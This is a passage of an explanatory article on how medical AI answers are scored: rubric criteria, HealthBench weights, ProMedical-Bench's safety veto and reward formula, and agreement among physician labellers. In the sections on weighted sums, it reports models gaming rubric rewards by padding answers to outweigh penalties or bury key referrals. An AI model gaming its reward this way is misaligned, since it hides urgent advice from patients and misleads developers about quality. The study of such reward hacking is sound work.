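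One criterion in the same case combines two requirements, which is a common fault. The answer must both respond to the query and recommend professional advice. Ravichandran and colleagues marked the criterion as met because the answer recommended a professional, and their explanation doesn't mention whether it responded to the query. Two separate criteria would have required them to judge each requirement.

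### Where the dimensions overlap

"Give 10 ml" fails the context criterion in the table, but it could as easily fail accuracy or completeness. Children's paracetamol syrup is sold in some countries at both 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. Ten millilitres of the weaker syrup contains 240 mg, the right dose, while the same volume of the stronger one contains 500 mg, about double. A physician could mark the answer down for accuracy because the dose may be wrong, for completeness because it omits a warning to check the label, or for context because it gives a volume without first establishing the syrup's strength.

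*RubricsTree* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating personal health assistants, describes completeness on HealthBench Hard as leaving out no critical details, caveats or follow-up steps, and context awareness as adapting the advice to the user's circumstances and implicit needs. A warning that matters only to one particular patient fits both definitions, so they don't settle which criterion it belongs under.

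HealthBench's own criteria also cross these boundaries. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has a falling oxygen level, and a completeness criterion requires the emergency referral to appear early and clearly. In another, an accuracy criterion requires a "factually correct and safe, complete response", which covers at least two dimensions and arguably safety.

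A criterion's label doesn't change an answer's total score, but it affects what a reader concludes from the breakdown. On HealthBench Hard, DR. INFO scored 0.73 for accuracy and 0.58 for completeness. If missing emergency referrals count as incompleteness, some of that gap could be dangerous, but a reader might conclude that the assistant is usually right and just a little brief. The breakdown doesn't show how much of the gap is dangerous.

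Overlap also makes it easy to count one failure twice. In the haemophilia case, an answer gains 10 points for telling the user early to get emergency help and loses 10 for never doing so. The two answers therefore differ by 20 points on this one behaviour, in a rubric with a maximum of 25. The physicians may have intended that emphasis, but readers couldn't tell from either criterion alone.

### From points to a score

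Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is

score = points from all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

Suppose a rubric has four criteria: +10 for referring the patient to emergency care, +5 and +3 for two pieces of useful advice, and −8 for a wrong dose. The denominator is 18, the sum of the positive points without the penalty, so an answer that earns all 18 and avoids the wrong dose scores 100%.

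Suppose one answer gets 10 points for referring the patient to emergency care and 3 for meeting another criterion, but loses 8 for giving the wrong dose. It scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 18 = 5/18, or 28%. A second answer never mentions emergency care but meets the 5-point and 3-point criteria, so it scores 8/18, or 44%. If a developer built a preference pair from these scores, the second answer would be labeled as chosen even though it omits the emergency care the patient needs.

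Whether that ranking is wrong depends on the dose. The referral may come too late if the error could kill within minutes, but it is worth far more than the useful advice if hospital staff would probably catch the error. The weights reflect a guess about this, and small changes to them reverse the result. With a penalty of −5 the two answers would tie at 44%, and with −4 the answer with the referral would win.

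Zheng, Li and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as compensatory, because points earned in one place make up for points lost elsewhere. In the tuberculosis case, for example, DR. INFO did not refer the deteriorating patient but still scored 50%, because it earned the other 5 points for a relevant reply that sought no unnecessary context. A safety veto would prevent this by making an answer with more safety violations lose outright.

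The treatment of negative totals also affects a model's score. In the haemophilia case, DR. INFO lost 10 points for not directing the user to emergency help and earned 7 for mentioning fluids, a total of −3 out of 25, or −12%. Ravichandran and colleagues' procedure raises any answer's negative score to zero before averaging. *InclusionMed* describes a procedure for a later version of the benchmark that keeps negative scores until it has averaged all the answers. Two answers that score 60% and −40% would average 30% under the first procedure and 10% under the second. If every negative score becomes zero, a dangerous answer lowers a model's average no more than a useless one, which is hard to defend for a medical benchmark.

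ClinConsensus is built to stop answers from collecting credit for scattered, minor points. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer earns nothing unless it meets at least 10. If s is the number of criteria met,

score = max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores zero, one that meets 10 scores about 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The threshold comes from doctors at top-tier Chinese hospitals, who answered 285 of the cases. A separate group graded their answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The eleven models that Zheng, Li and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule.

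This rule penalises thin answers but does less for safety. An answer could omit the emergency referral, meet 20 other criteria and score 52%. Under HealthBench's weights, that omission would at least lose the answer many points. Zheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how severe an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Other ways of dividing up quality

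The physicians who labelled Med-RewardBench chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Two of these criteria, creativity and responsiveness, fit medicine poorly. Ding and colleagues define creativity as offering insightful or innovative interpretations of the instruction, yet they open their paper by contrasting medicine with fields that can tolerate some creativity. An innovative reading of a chest X-ray could be brilliant but is more likely to be speculation. They define responsiveness as giving timely and appropriate feedback to patients' questions, but physicians cannot judge timeliness from a written reply to a single question.

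Neither Med-RewardBench nor HealthBench has a dimension for harm. MOOVE, another project that collects physicians' preferences, includes both harmlessness and uncertainty management. In HealthBench, handling uncertainty is part of accuracy, and harmful advice may lower the score on any of several dimensions. A developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are dangerous would have to go through the individual criteria.

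OpenAI now describes its health evaluations more broadly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* lists safety and escalation to medical care among the qualities they assess, along with accuracy, communication, context and completeness.

InclusionMed provides some evidence that a finer division of criteria is useful. It uses a language model to sort criteria into eight types and reports how often ten leading models met each type on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark for clinicians. The models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, with a median pass rate of 66.1%, and best on adapting to the user's context and resources, at 79.7%. HealthBench would count both types as context awareness, so a single context score would have hidden the difference between them.

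Scoring safety separately from accuracy can also show differences between models that accuracy alone would understate. Claude Opus 5.5 met 77.4% of the accuracy criteria and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 66.5%, a gap of 11 points. On the safety criteria, they met 81.1% and 59.4% respectively, a gap twice as large.

More dimensions create more boundaries to argue about, and the labels from InclusionMed's model may be wrong in borderline cases. For a reward model, a dimension seems worth adding if a low score would change what developers do. A low safety score would stop most developers from releasing a model, but it isn't clear what they would do about a low creativity score.

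### Who writes the criteria

Writing a separate rubric for each question is slow. Each ClinConsensus case took about 8 to 16 physician-hours, including writing the case itself, plus 2 to 4 hours for an independent review. Each case has 30 criteria, a number chosen after a pilot in which most cases needed 28 to 32. The physicians could refer to a bank of 73 general criteria, one of which checks that the model doesn't replace real content with "please consult a physician". Even so, about 42% of the benchmark's criteria apply to only one case.

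A cheaper method is to let a language model write the first draft of the criteria. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make HealthRubrics, a set of 7,034 medical questions with two answers each. GPT-5.1 first picked out the medical questions from 103,575 that people had asked chatbots. Three physicians then chose the better answer to each question by majority vote. GPT-5.1 received each question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.

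One physician reviewed each draft rubric, marked wrong or ambiguous criteria, and suggested missing ones. A second physician checked the changes, and the rubric went back for another round unless both approved it. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

The work took 632 physician-hours and cost about $15,000. That comes to 5.4 minutes per question, shared between at least two physicians, even if they spent none of those hours choosing between the answers. Geng and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for one item. A doctor can probably spot a false criterion in two or three minutes. Noticing that a plausible list of 15 criteria lacks the one about kidney function takes longer, because the doctor has to think through the case without the list. The high approval rate in the first round could therefore reflect either good drafts or quick reviews.

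The drafting prompt also requires criteria to be worded positively, so a rubric would have to give credit for avoiding a wrong dose instead of penalising one. An answer that doesn't mention the drug might then earn that credit. The prompt tells GPT-5.1 which answer won, so the model may describe the features of that answer instead of what any good answer needs. Lyu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing it to write criteria that generalise.

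*MedRealMM* faces the same risk, because its model drafts each rubric from the physician's original reply to the patient. Physicians revise or remove criteria that are too specific to that reply, and send the rubric back until they have no further changes.

Better instructions can prevent some faults before a physician sees the draft. *PhysAssistBench*, the benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), tests assistants that work with patients' electronic records. Its rubric-writing model must produce 3 to 6 criteria that a grader can answer separately with yes or no. Each must refer to actual values, so "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable but "mentions the creatinine value" is not. For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that the response makes no dangerous recommendation. The model must also verify the reference answer before copying its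 conclusions. If a conclusion is debatable, the criteria must test the reasoning instead.

Some developers avoid writing a new rubric for every question. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses the criteria from HealthBench's health data theme into 29 general ones. The researchers converted each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a program to group criteria with similar vectors. They then cleaned up the groups by hand and wrote one general criterion for each. For example, they merged a criterion against inventing patient details and another against inventing laboratory results into one against fabrication.

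A language model rates each of the 29 criteria for relevance to the question on a five-point scale, and the system keeps those with high ratings. Applying all 29 to every question would add noise, since a criterion about the layout of a clinical note is irrelevant to most conversations. An answer gains one point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each undesirable criterion it meets.

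This saves physicians a great deal of time but discards their judgement about which criteria matter most. In the emergency referral example, if the criteria had equal weights and the total were divided by the number of positive criteria, the answer with the referral and the wrong dose would score (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or 33%. The answer without the referral, which leaves the patient at home, would score 2/3, or 67%, and its lead would grow from about 17 points to 33. The list's criteria were also designed for summarising notes and laboratory results, so they may not cover what matters in an emergency.

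HealthPrinciples, the reusable set from Lyu and colleagues, keeps more of the context. They sorted their physician-approved criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and condensed them into 119 principles. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the situation, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into criteria for that question. When a serious cause is possible but not certain, one principle requires calm language and ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care.

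The classification is the weak point. If GPT-5.1 classed a message about mild chest discomfort as routine, the rubric might lack any criterion about urgent care. A physician writing the rubric by hand could make the same mistake, but GPT-5.1 would probably repeat it for every similar message.

### Scores in late 2026 and HealthBench's successor

HealthBench now barely separates the leading models. In November 2026, InclusionMed reported that the scores of eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. The project therefore dropped HealthBench from its index. The Consensus subset leaves almost no room for improvement, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant scores 94.7%, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*.

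HealthBench Hard left more room for improvement, at least until early 2026. Ravichandran and colleagues list OpenAI's results as 46% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for GPT-5.2, so newer models did not always score higher. They report 68% for DR. INFO, which searches medical sources before it answers. The company behind DR. INFO ran that test itself, while the scores for rival models come from published results. Scores from different runs may not be directly comparable because the grader may differ. For example, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the benchmark, uses GPT-4o mini by default instead of GPT-4.1.

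OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consultations about a patient's care, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, which addresses one weakness of the original. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians settled each rubric over three rounds of review. The score is also adjusted for length, so a model gains less from adding text that might meet more criteria. According to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its own models at the time. This may have put those models at a disadvantage against competitors.

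When HealthBench Professional was released, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals, scored 59.0%. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists a score of 43.7% for physicians' written answers. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, according to Vellum's summary of OpenAI's launch table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%.

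The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians had unlimited time and web access, which makes their low score surprising. In ClinConsensus, doctors' answers also met only about a third of the criteria that other doctors had written. This may be because a doctor writing a rubric lists everything a good answer might contain, while a doctor answering a question writes what seems to matter most. If so, a model that outscores physicians covers more of the list, which is useful but isn't the same as better clinical judgement.

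The overall scores also hide large differences between kinds of task. Among the ten leading models in InclusionMed's index, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for patient communication, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. Safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest, but its score of 59.5 for medical understanding was close to the median of 60.5.

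HealthBench Professional doesn't fully replace HealthBench, because its users are clinicians. After InclusionMed dropped HealthBench, it had no benchmark designed mainly to test answers to patients and the public, so its index wouldn't cover a question like the one from the couple with the blood test.

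## Deciding which answer wins when the criteria conflict

A rubric can show that one answer includes the emergency referral but gets a dose wrong, while the other omits the referral but has no dosing error. Developers must still decide how to handle the conflict. They can add up weighted points, rank the criteria so that some always come first, or keep a separate label for each criterion without picking an overall winner.

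HealthBench and *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital inpatients, both add points and use the same range of weights. In ProMedical-Bench, Geng and colleagues use a veto to rank safety first. They still add weighted points for ordinary criteria and train their reward model on separate labels, so their project uses all three methods.

### Building ProMedical-Bench

Geng and colleagues at the healthcare arm of the Chinese company iFlytek started with 823,703 items from nine public datasets of exam questions, research questions and patients' conversations with doctors. A program removed questions that were close in meaning to many others. DeepSeek-R1 then rated difficulty from 0 to 10, and they kept questions rated 5 to 9. This left 51,990 questions for training. The 795 test items went through the same steps but came from separate source questions.

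The group replaced the datasets' answers, many of which were short or noisy, with new ones from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All three models are capable, so obviously bad answers should be rare. However, the benchmark also tests the Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 as graders, and they may give their own answers higher scores.

Gemini 3 Pro drafted a rubric for each question, guided by experts' instructions and sample rubrics. Physicians corrected the drafts in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became samples for the next batch. In the end, 96.4% of the drafts passed the physicians' review.

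Each rubric has proficiency criteria for basic quality, excellence criteria that add a bonus, and safety criteria that list forbidden behaviour. One question asks whether endurance sport raises the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) after treatment for a related rhythm disorder. A proficiency criterion gives 0.08 points for stating that high-level endurance sport is an established risk factor. An excellence criterion rewards reassurance that the treatment usually works. A safety criterion forbids using discriminatory language about athletes or disclosing private patient data. None of the three models is likely to violate this safety criterion, and it would not catch clinical harm such as advice to stop a blood thinner.

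Completeness makes up 30.5% of the criteria and accuracy 28.3%, followed by communication (18.1%), context awareness (14.7%) and instruction following (8.5%).

For a more detailed test, Geng and colleagues compared the two answers to each question on one criterion at a time. After they dropped the criteria that did not separate the answers, 5,505 comparisons remained: 3,625 for proficiency, 1,650 for excellence and only 230 for safety. The two answers can therefore differ in safety on at most 230 of the 795 items (29%), and the safety veto cannot affect the result for the rest.

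### The ranking rule

Each answer receives three scores. Proficiency is a weighted sum,

S1 = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where v is the verdict on a criterion and w its weight. The weights add up to 1. Excellence, S2, is the number of bonus criteria the answer meets, and S3 is the number of safety violations. The rule for choosing the better answer has three steps:

1. The answer with fewer safety violations wins.
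2. If the violations are equal, the answer with higher proficiency wins.
3. If proficiency is also equal, the answer with more bonuses wins.

This is a lexicographic ranking. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Take two made-up answers:

| Answer | Safety violations | Proficiency | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 3 |

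Answer A wins at the first step, so its much lower proficiency is not considered. A weighted sum could give the opposite result. If each bonus added 0.1 and each violation subtracted 0.2, A would score 0.72 and B would score 0.95 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.05. A would win only if the penalty exceeded 0.53.

### Turning the ranking into a training reward

Training needs a number for each answer, so Geng and colleagues convert the three scores into a reward:

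reward = clip(S1 + α × S2, 0, 1 + β) − λ × S3

The first part measures usefulness. Each bonus adds α, and "clip" keeps the total between 0 and 1 + β, so bonuses can still raise it slightly when proficiency is perfect. Each violation then subtracts λ, which must be at least 1 + β.

With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2 as illustrative values, answer A gets 0.62 + 0.1 = 0.72. Answer B's usefulness is 0.95 + 0.3 = 1.25, which the clip reduces to 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 for its one violation leaves a reward of 0.

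An answer with a violation can never score above zero, because usefulness is at most 1 + β and a single violation subtracts at least that much. Answers without violations never score below zero. If λ were only 1, B would score 0.2 and beat a safe but nearly useless answer that scores 0.1. When λ is exactly 1 + β, B still ties with a safe answer that is completely useless, so a slightly larger penalty would be better.

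The reward doesn't fully match the ranking rule. Suppose two safe answers have proficiency scores of 0.70 and 0.62, and only the second earns a bonus. The ranking rule places the first higher, but the second gets the higher reward, 0.72 against 0.70. A policy model could therefore learn to give up some accuracy for warmth, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

Geng and colleagues also claim that their strict ranking stops training from moving towards unsafe answers. That seems too strong, because their training method rewards each answer relative to the others in a group of eight. If all eight contain one violation and their usefulness scores range from 0.4 to 0.9, their rewards range from −0.8 to −0.3. The answer with a reward of −0.3 is above average, so training makes it more likely even though it contains a violation. The penalty works as intended only when the group contains enough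 safe answers.

### Where strict ranking goes wrong

Under a strict rule, a single wrongly detected violation can decide which answer wins. In one case from Geng and colleagues, a user writes "if you are a doctor" and asks what to expect after an aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. The answer begins with a statement that it comes from an AI, not a medical doctor. The first draft of the rubric counted this honest statement as a failure to play the doctor and vetoed the answer. If physicians had not corrected the rubric, the answer would have lost to any rival without violations, however poor.

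Such mistakes add up across criteria. Suppose a rubric has five safety criteria and a grader wrongly reports a violation on each one 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the grader will flag about 10% of safe answers. In pairs where both answers are safe, one will receive more false alarms than the other about 17% of the time. The better answer will lose in roughly half of those cases, so about 9% of the labels for these pairs will be wrong. Under the weighted sum above, a false alarm would subtract only 0.2 points and would reverse the label only when the two scores were close.

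The instructions for LLM judges make this kind of error more likely because "adheres" is a good result for most criteria, but for safety criteria it means that the answer contains something the criterion forbids.

Excellence has the opposite problem, because it almost never affects which answer wins. Most proficiency weights lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so two answers will seldom have exactly the same total. They can tie, for example when each misses one criterion worth 0.03. The answers differ on only four or five proficiency criteria per item on average, so ties are a little more likely than the length of the rubrics suggests. Even so, 30% of the single-criterion comparisons test excellence.

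Counting violations also ignores how serious they are. Another of Geng and colleagues' cases concerns a 35-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain and raised levels of two pancreatic enzymes. Both answers identify acute pancreatitis. The winning answer calls it the most likely diagnosis, while the losing answer says the enzymes "confirm the diagnosis" and is vetoed for making an unauthorised diagnosis. Doctors do usually diagnose pancreatitis from typical pain and clearly raised enzymes, so the wording seems a small fault at most. The losing answer also earned a bonus for its detail on mortality, even though its claim that mortality without treatment approaches 100% looks far too high, since most cases are mild.

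Suppose one answer invents a medical career and claims to confirm a diagnosis, while another recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If the answer with fewer violations wins, the second answer wins, because it has one violation and the first has two.

A scale of harm would help decide which answer wins. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful recommendations into five levels taken from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers used the more severe level. A benchmark could prefer the answer whose worst violation is less severe, and count violations only if the worst ones are equally severe.

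Omissions are harder to fix. The violations in Geng and colleagues' examples are all statements, such as false credentials, and in one case an answer that lacks a disclaimer loses only some credit for completeness. Yet leaving something out is often the greater danger. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of models on clinical consultations, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026) rates harm from omissions separately from harm done by bad advice, and the average for omissions was higher in all six models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for bad advice.

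If a veto covers only dangerous statements, an answer that recommends nothing would beat a thorough answer with one minor violation, because it contains no dangerous statements. Developers can prevent this by also counting critical omissions as violations, such as not telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. They would then have to foresee which omissions are critical for each question.

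### The case against adding points

Geng and colleagues accept a rigid rule because they think a weighted sum lets a model offset harm with bonuses. If a violation subtracts 0.2 from the score and a bonus adds 0.1, two extra bonuses cancel one violation, and training will lead the model to make such trades if they are easy.

Their experiment supports this. When they replaced the veto with an ordinary penalty, safety compliance fell from 90.26% to 82.65%, while scores for proficiency and excellence rose by only a quarter of a point. They noticed the model writing very long answers to outweigh the penalties. The 90.26% may be a mistake, because in the paper's main results it is the same reward model's proficiency score, and the safety score on pairs is 87.39%. Safety compliance would still fall by nearly five points from that lower figure.

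*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a weighted sum of medical criteria as its reward. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria from HealthBench Consensus fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Training had not used the Consensus criteria, which mostly test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

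The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the advice, name one more item and still receive a much higher reward.

When the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria in the weighted sum, the score on the physicians' criteria stayed low, at 25.3. They had more success when they grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, without changing the wording of the criteria.

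These results are strong evidence against scoring every criterion separately and adding up the points, but weaker evidence for an absolute veto. The researchers' full method, which also rewrites each group as a single description, scored 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit and 36.3 with partial credit, both far below the untrained model's score. The judge was a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with one another.

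Another weakness of weighted sums is that a criterion's stated weight may not match its effect on the total. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied general rubrics whose judge gives a degree of confidence for each criterion. Suppose two criteria have equal weight. On the first, the judge's average confidence is 0.9 for answers that meet the criterion and 0.1 for those that don't. On the second, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first criterion then raises the total four times as much, on average, as meeting the second.

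When Fan and colleagues corrected this imbalance in the confidence scores, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Reducing each score to yes or no was much worse, at 31.4%, partly because it produced many ties. An automated grader is therefore unlikely to be as precise as small weights such as ProMedical-Bench's 0.02 and 0.05 imply.

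### Rules between a sum and a veto

Many developers combine the two methods. For instance, the reward in *Doctor-R1* (2025) first checks for critical failures, each with its own penalty, and adds up eight weighted scores only if it finds none. These mixed rules differ mainly in what triggers the veto and how large the penalty is.

A safety rule raises fewer false alarms when its trigger is narrow. *MedConsultBench* (2026) caps the total score of an unsafe model, and its list of violations includes drugs that a patient must never take and major drug interactions. A program can check for both more reliably than it can check for an "incorrect persona". In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulation of emergency medicine, many of the safety-critical criteria depend on whether the model placed a particular order, which the system's log records.

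*HealthCraft* penalizes violations more harshly than ProMedical-Bench. One failed safety-critical criterion reduces the reward to zero, and models often met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored nothing. That may be right for judging whether a model is fit for an emergency department, but it is less useful for training, because an attempt that nearly succeeded gets the same reward as one that achieved nothing. Under Geng and colleagues' formula, a more useful answer with one violation still scores higher than a less useful one.

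A threshold can also make the final score jump abruptly. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), three judges score an answer, one of them for safety. If the safety score is at or below a threshold, it becomes the final score. Otherwise, the final score is the average of all three. If the threshold is 2 and the other two scores are both 5, a disagreement over whether safety deserves a 2 or a 3 changes the final score from 2 to 4.3.

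*GAPS* (2025) seems to offer the most sensible compromise. A critical error sets the score to zero, while three lower grades of error carry penalties that increase with severity. An answer that recommends an overdose could then score zero, while one with overconfident wording would lose a few points. Someone must still decide which errors are critical, but physicians are used to making that judgment.

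### Keeping a separate label for each criterion

An overall label leaves out the reasons for a preference. Of the two replies to the couple with the blood test, A is better at avoiding false credentials and B is better at emotional support. A reward model trained only on the fact that A won might learn to penalize warmth rather than false credentials.

Geng and colleagues avoid this by making the criterion part of the reward model's input. They turn one preference pair into several training examples, one for each criterion, and label each example separately. The model then learns

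P(A beats B on criterion c) = sigmoid(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score for each criterion. On false credentials, the reward model might give A a score of 1.5 and B a score of −0.5, so the probability that A is better is 88%. On emotional support, the same answers might score 0.2 and 1.4, so B is more likely to be better. When Geng and colleagues removed the criterion from the input, accuracy on pairs fell from 88.5% to 83.2%.

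Vetoes are difficult for this method because training on comparisons teaches the model which answer is better on a criterion, whereas a veto depends on whether a particular answer breaks a rule. Two answers can both be safe and still get different scores. Geng and colleagues therefore set thresholds that convert scores into verdicts such as "adheres" or "violation". The veto is only as reliable as those thresholds, and the 230 safety comparisons can't fully test them because they leave out pairs of equally safe answers.

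Other graders read the whole rubric at once. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which uses preference data to improve both rubric writing and the judge that applies the rubrics.

Separate labels are also useful for reporting results. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), an automated rater scores safety from 1 to 5, separately from quality of care. An unnecessary referral to the emergency department is poor care but still scores a 4 or 5 for safety. Readers can then see when a model scores well on safety only because it sends everyone to hospital. Training still requires a single reward, so the developer has to combine the labels eventually.

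### Who decided the labels

Geng and colleagues say that ten physicians labeled ProMedical-Bench, independently checking every answer to the 795 questions against its rubric. A third, senior physician settled disagreements about which answer was better. The physicians' agreement was 0.88 by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts near-misses as partial agreement.

An appendix to the same paper names GPT-4.1 as the "authoritative adjudicator for pairwise comparisons". Its instructions are to compare two answers only on the given criteria and to ignore style and length unless a criterion mentions them.

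The two descriptions probably apply to different parts of the benchmark. The physicians seem to have supplied the verdicts on individual answers and the overall preferences for the 795 items. The appendix describes checking graders' verdicts on individual answers against experts' labels but mentions no experts for the pairwise test, so GPT-4.1 seems to have labelled the 5,505 single-criterion comparisons. It could instead have served as another grader for comparison, but it does not appear in the results table.

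Geng and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to label their training data, where it agreed with physicians on 93.2% of verdicts. If it was equally reliable on the 5,505 comparisons, about 370 of them have the wrong label, more than the total number of safety comparisons. Accuracy on these pairs would measure agreement with GPT-4.1, and the physicians' kappa of 0.88 would not be evidence that the labels are correct.

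## Collecting physicians' labels and measuring their agreement

Physicians often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *MedSonor*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) asked six physicians to compare models' answers to questions that came with a medical sound, such as a cough or a heartbeat. When two of them judged the same pair of answers, they made the same choice only 59.6% of the time. Yet Geng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 among the physicians who labelled ProMedical-Bench. The two groups did different tasks and the two figures measure agreement in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that one group was more careful.

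### Who labels and what they see

Developers use the word "experts" for people with very different training. Yu and colleagues employed two attending physicians and four residents, who were still in specialist training. Ding and colleagues had three general practitioners label Med-RewardBench. These doctors had four to five years of clinical experience, but they judged images that specialists usually interpret, such as retinal angiograms. Zhang and colleagues describe their reviewers as clinicians, graduate students and researchers, so some of the votes in Medical RewardBench probably did not come from physicians. A researcher can check a claim against the literature but may have little experience of how a frightened patient might act on it.

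The information labellers see can also change their labels. Yu and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled the answers' positions, while Zhang and colleagues' reviewers could see how GPT-4 had scored each answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark models' short answers to German medical flashcards as correct or incorrect, and showed them the flashcard's answer as guidance. Physicians who rely on the same reference will tend to agree, even where it is wrong.

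This effect could be strong in MedPRMBench, the benchmark of reasoning steps. To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently review each of 1,000 items. Both saw the same proposed list of faulty steps, and if a physician accepted the list, it became that physician's labels. Two physicians who both accepted it therefore agreed on every step, however closely they had read the reasoning. The resulting kappa of 0.69 would be more convincing if the physicians had marked the faulty steps before seeing the list.

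Zheng and colleagues calculated kappa from the physicians' first responses, before later checks changed any labels. Physicians will appear to agree if kappa is calculated after they have discussed their disagreements or a senior colleague has settled them.

### How many physicians label each item

Developers with a fixed budget must choose between more items and more labels per item. Yu and colleagues had six physicians make 120 comparisons each, which took each physician about an hour and a half. All six judged the same 18 comparisons, and the other 612 went to one physician each. This is reasonable for ranking seven models, as the study did, because one physician's odd choices have little effect on a model's average. It would be a poor way to label a preference benchmark, where the grader is marked right or wrong on each pair.

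Philipp and colleagues found a good compromise between measuring agreement and labelling many questions. All ten physicians labelled the same 200 questions, with five answers each, which gave a solid measure of agreement. The other 3,600 questions went to two physicians each, and the tenth physician added a vote when the first two ratings produced no majority. This happened for 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (15%), and the extra vote settled 92% of them.

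A third physician's vote decides the label when two disagree, but it doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. An answer that two physicians call correct and one calls incorrect gets the same final label as one that all three call correct. A grader that sides with the dissenter is therefore penalized as much as one that contradicts all three physicians. Philipp and colleagues include the individual ratings in their benchmark, so users can tell split votes from unanimous ones.

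### Ties and disputed items

Ding and colleagues required physicians to choose one of two answers on every dimension, even when they saw no real difference. Yu and colleagues let physicians declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each model, or say that they could not judge the pair. Physicians chose the latter in only 12 of 720 judgements. A benchmark can keep tied pairs and require the grader to give both answers similar scores, but most developers leave out ties.

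Developers often drop disputed items too. Zhang and colleagues dropped 223 of their 1,000 pairs, partly by requiring two of the three reviewers to agree. When three reviewers choose between two answers, at least two must agree, so a pair could fail this test only if someone hadn't voted. Reviewers could skip a pair if they lacked the knowledge to judge it or if the question or answers contained errors, so the dropped pairs probably include hard questions that a benchmark should keep as well as faulty ones that it should drop.

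Abstentions can similarly leave hard items underrepresented. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The researchers excluded abstentions from the vote counts and dropped the 2% of answers that still had no majority.

Dropping disputed pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark easier than practice. Suppose a grader picks the majority's choice in 90% of the pairs that physicians agree on and 60% of the pairs they dispute. If 22% of pairs are disputed, the grader's accuracy is 0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 60%, or 83%. Without the disputed pairs it would be 90%, although the grader is no better. A reward model used in training will still have to score answers to questions like those in the dropped pairs. Developers could instead publish the disputed pairs as a separate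 set with its own score.

### How to read an agreement figure

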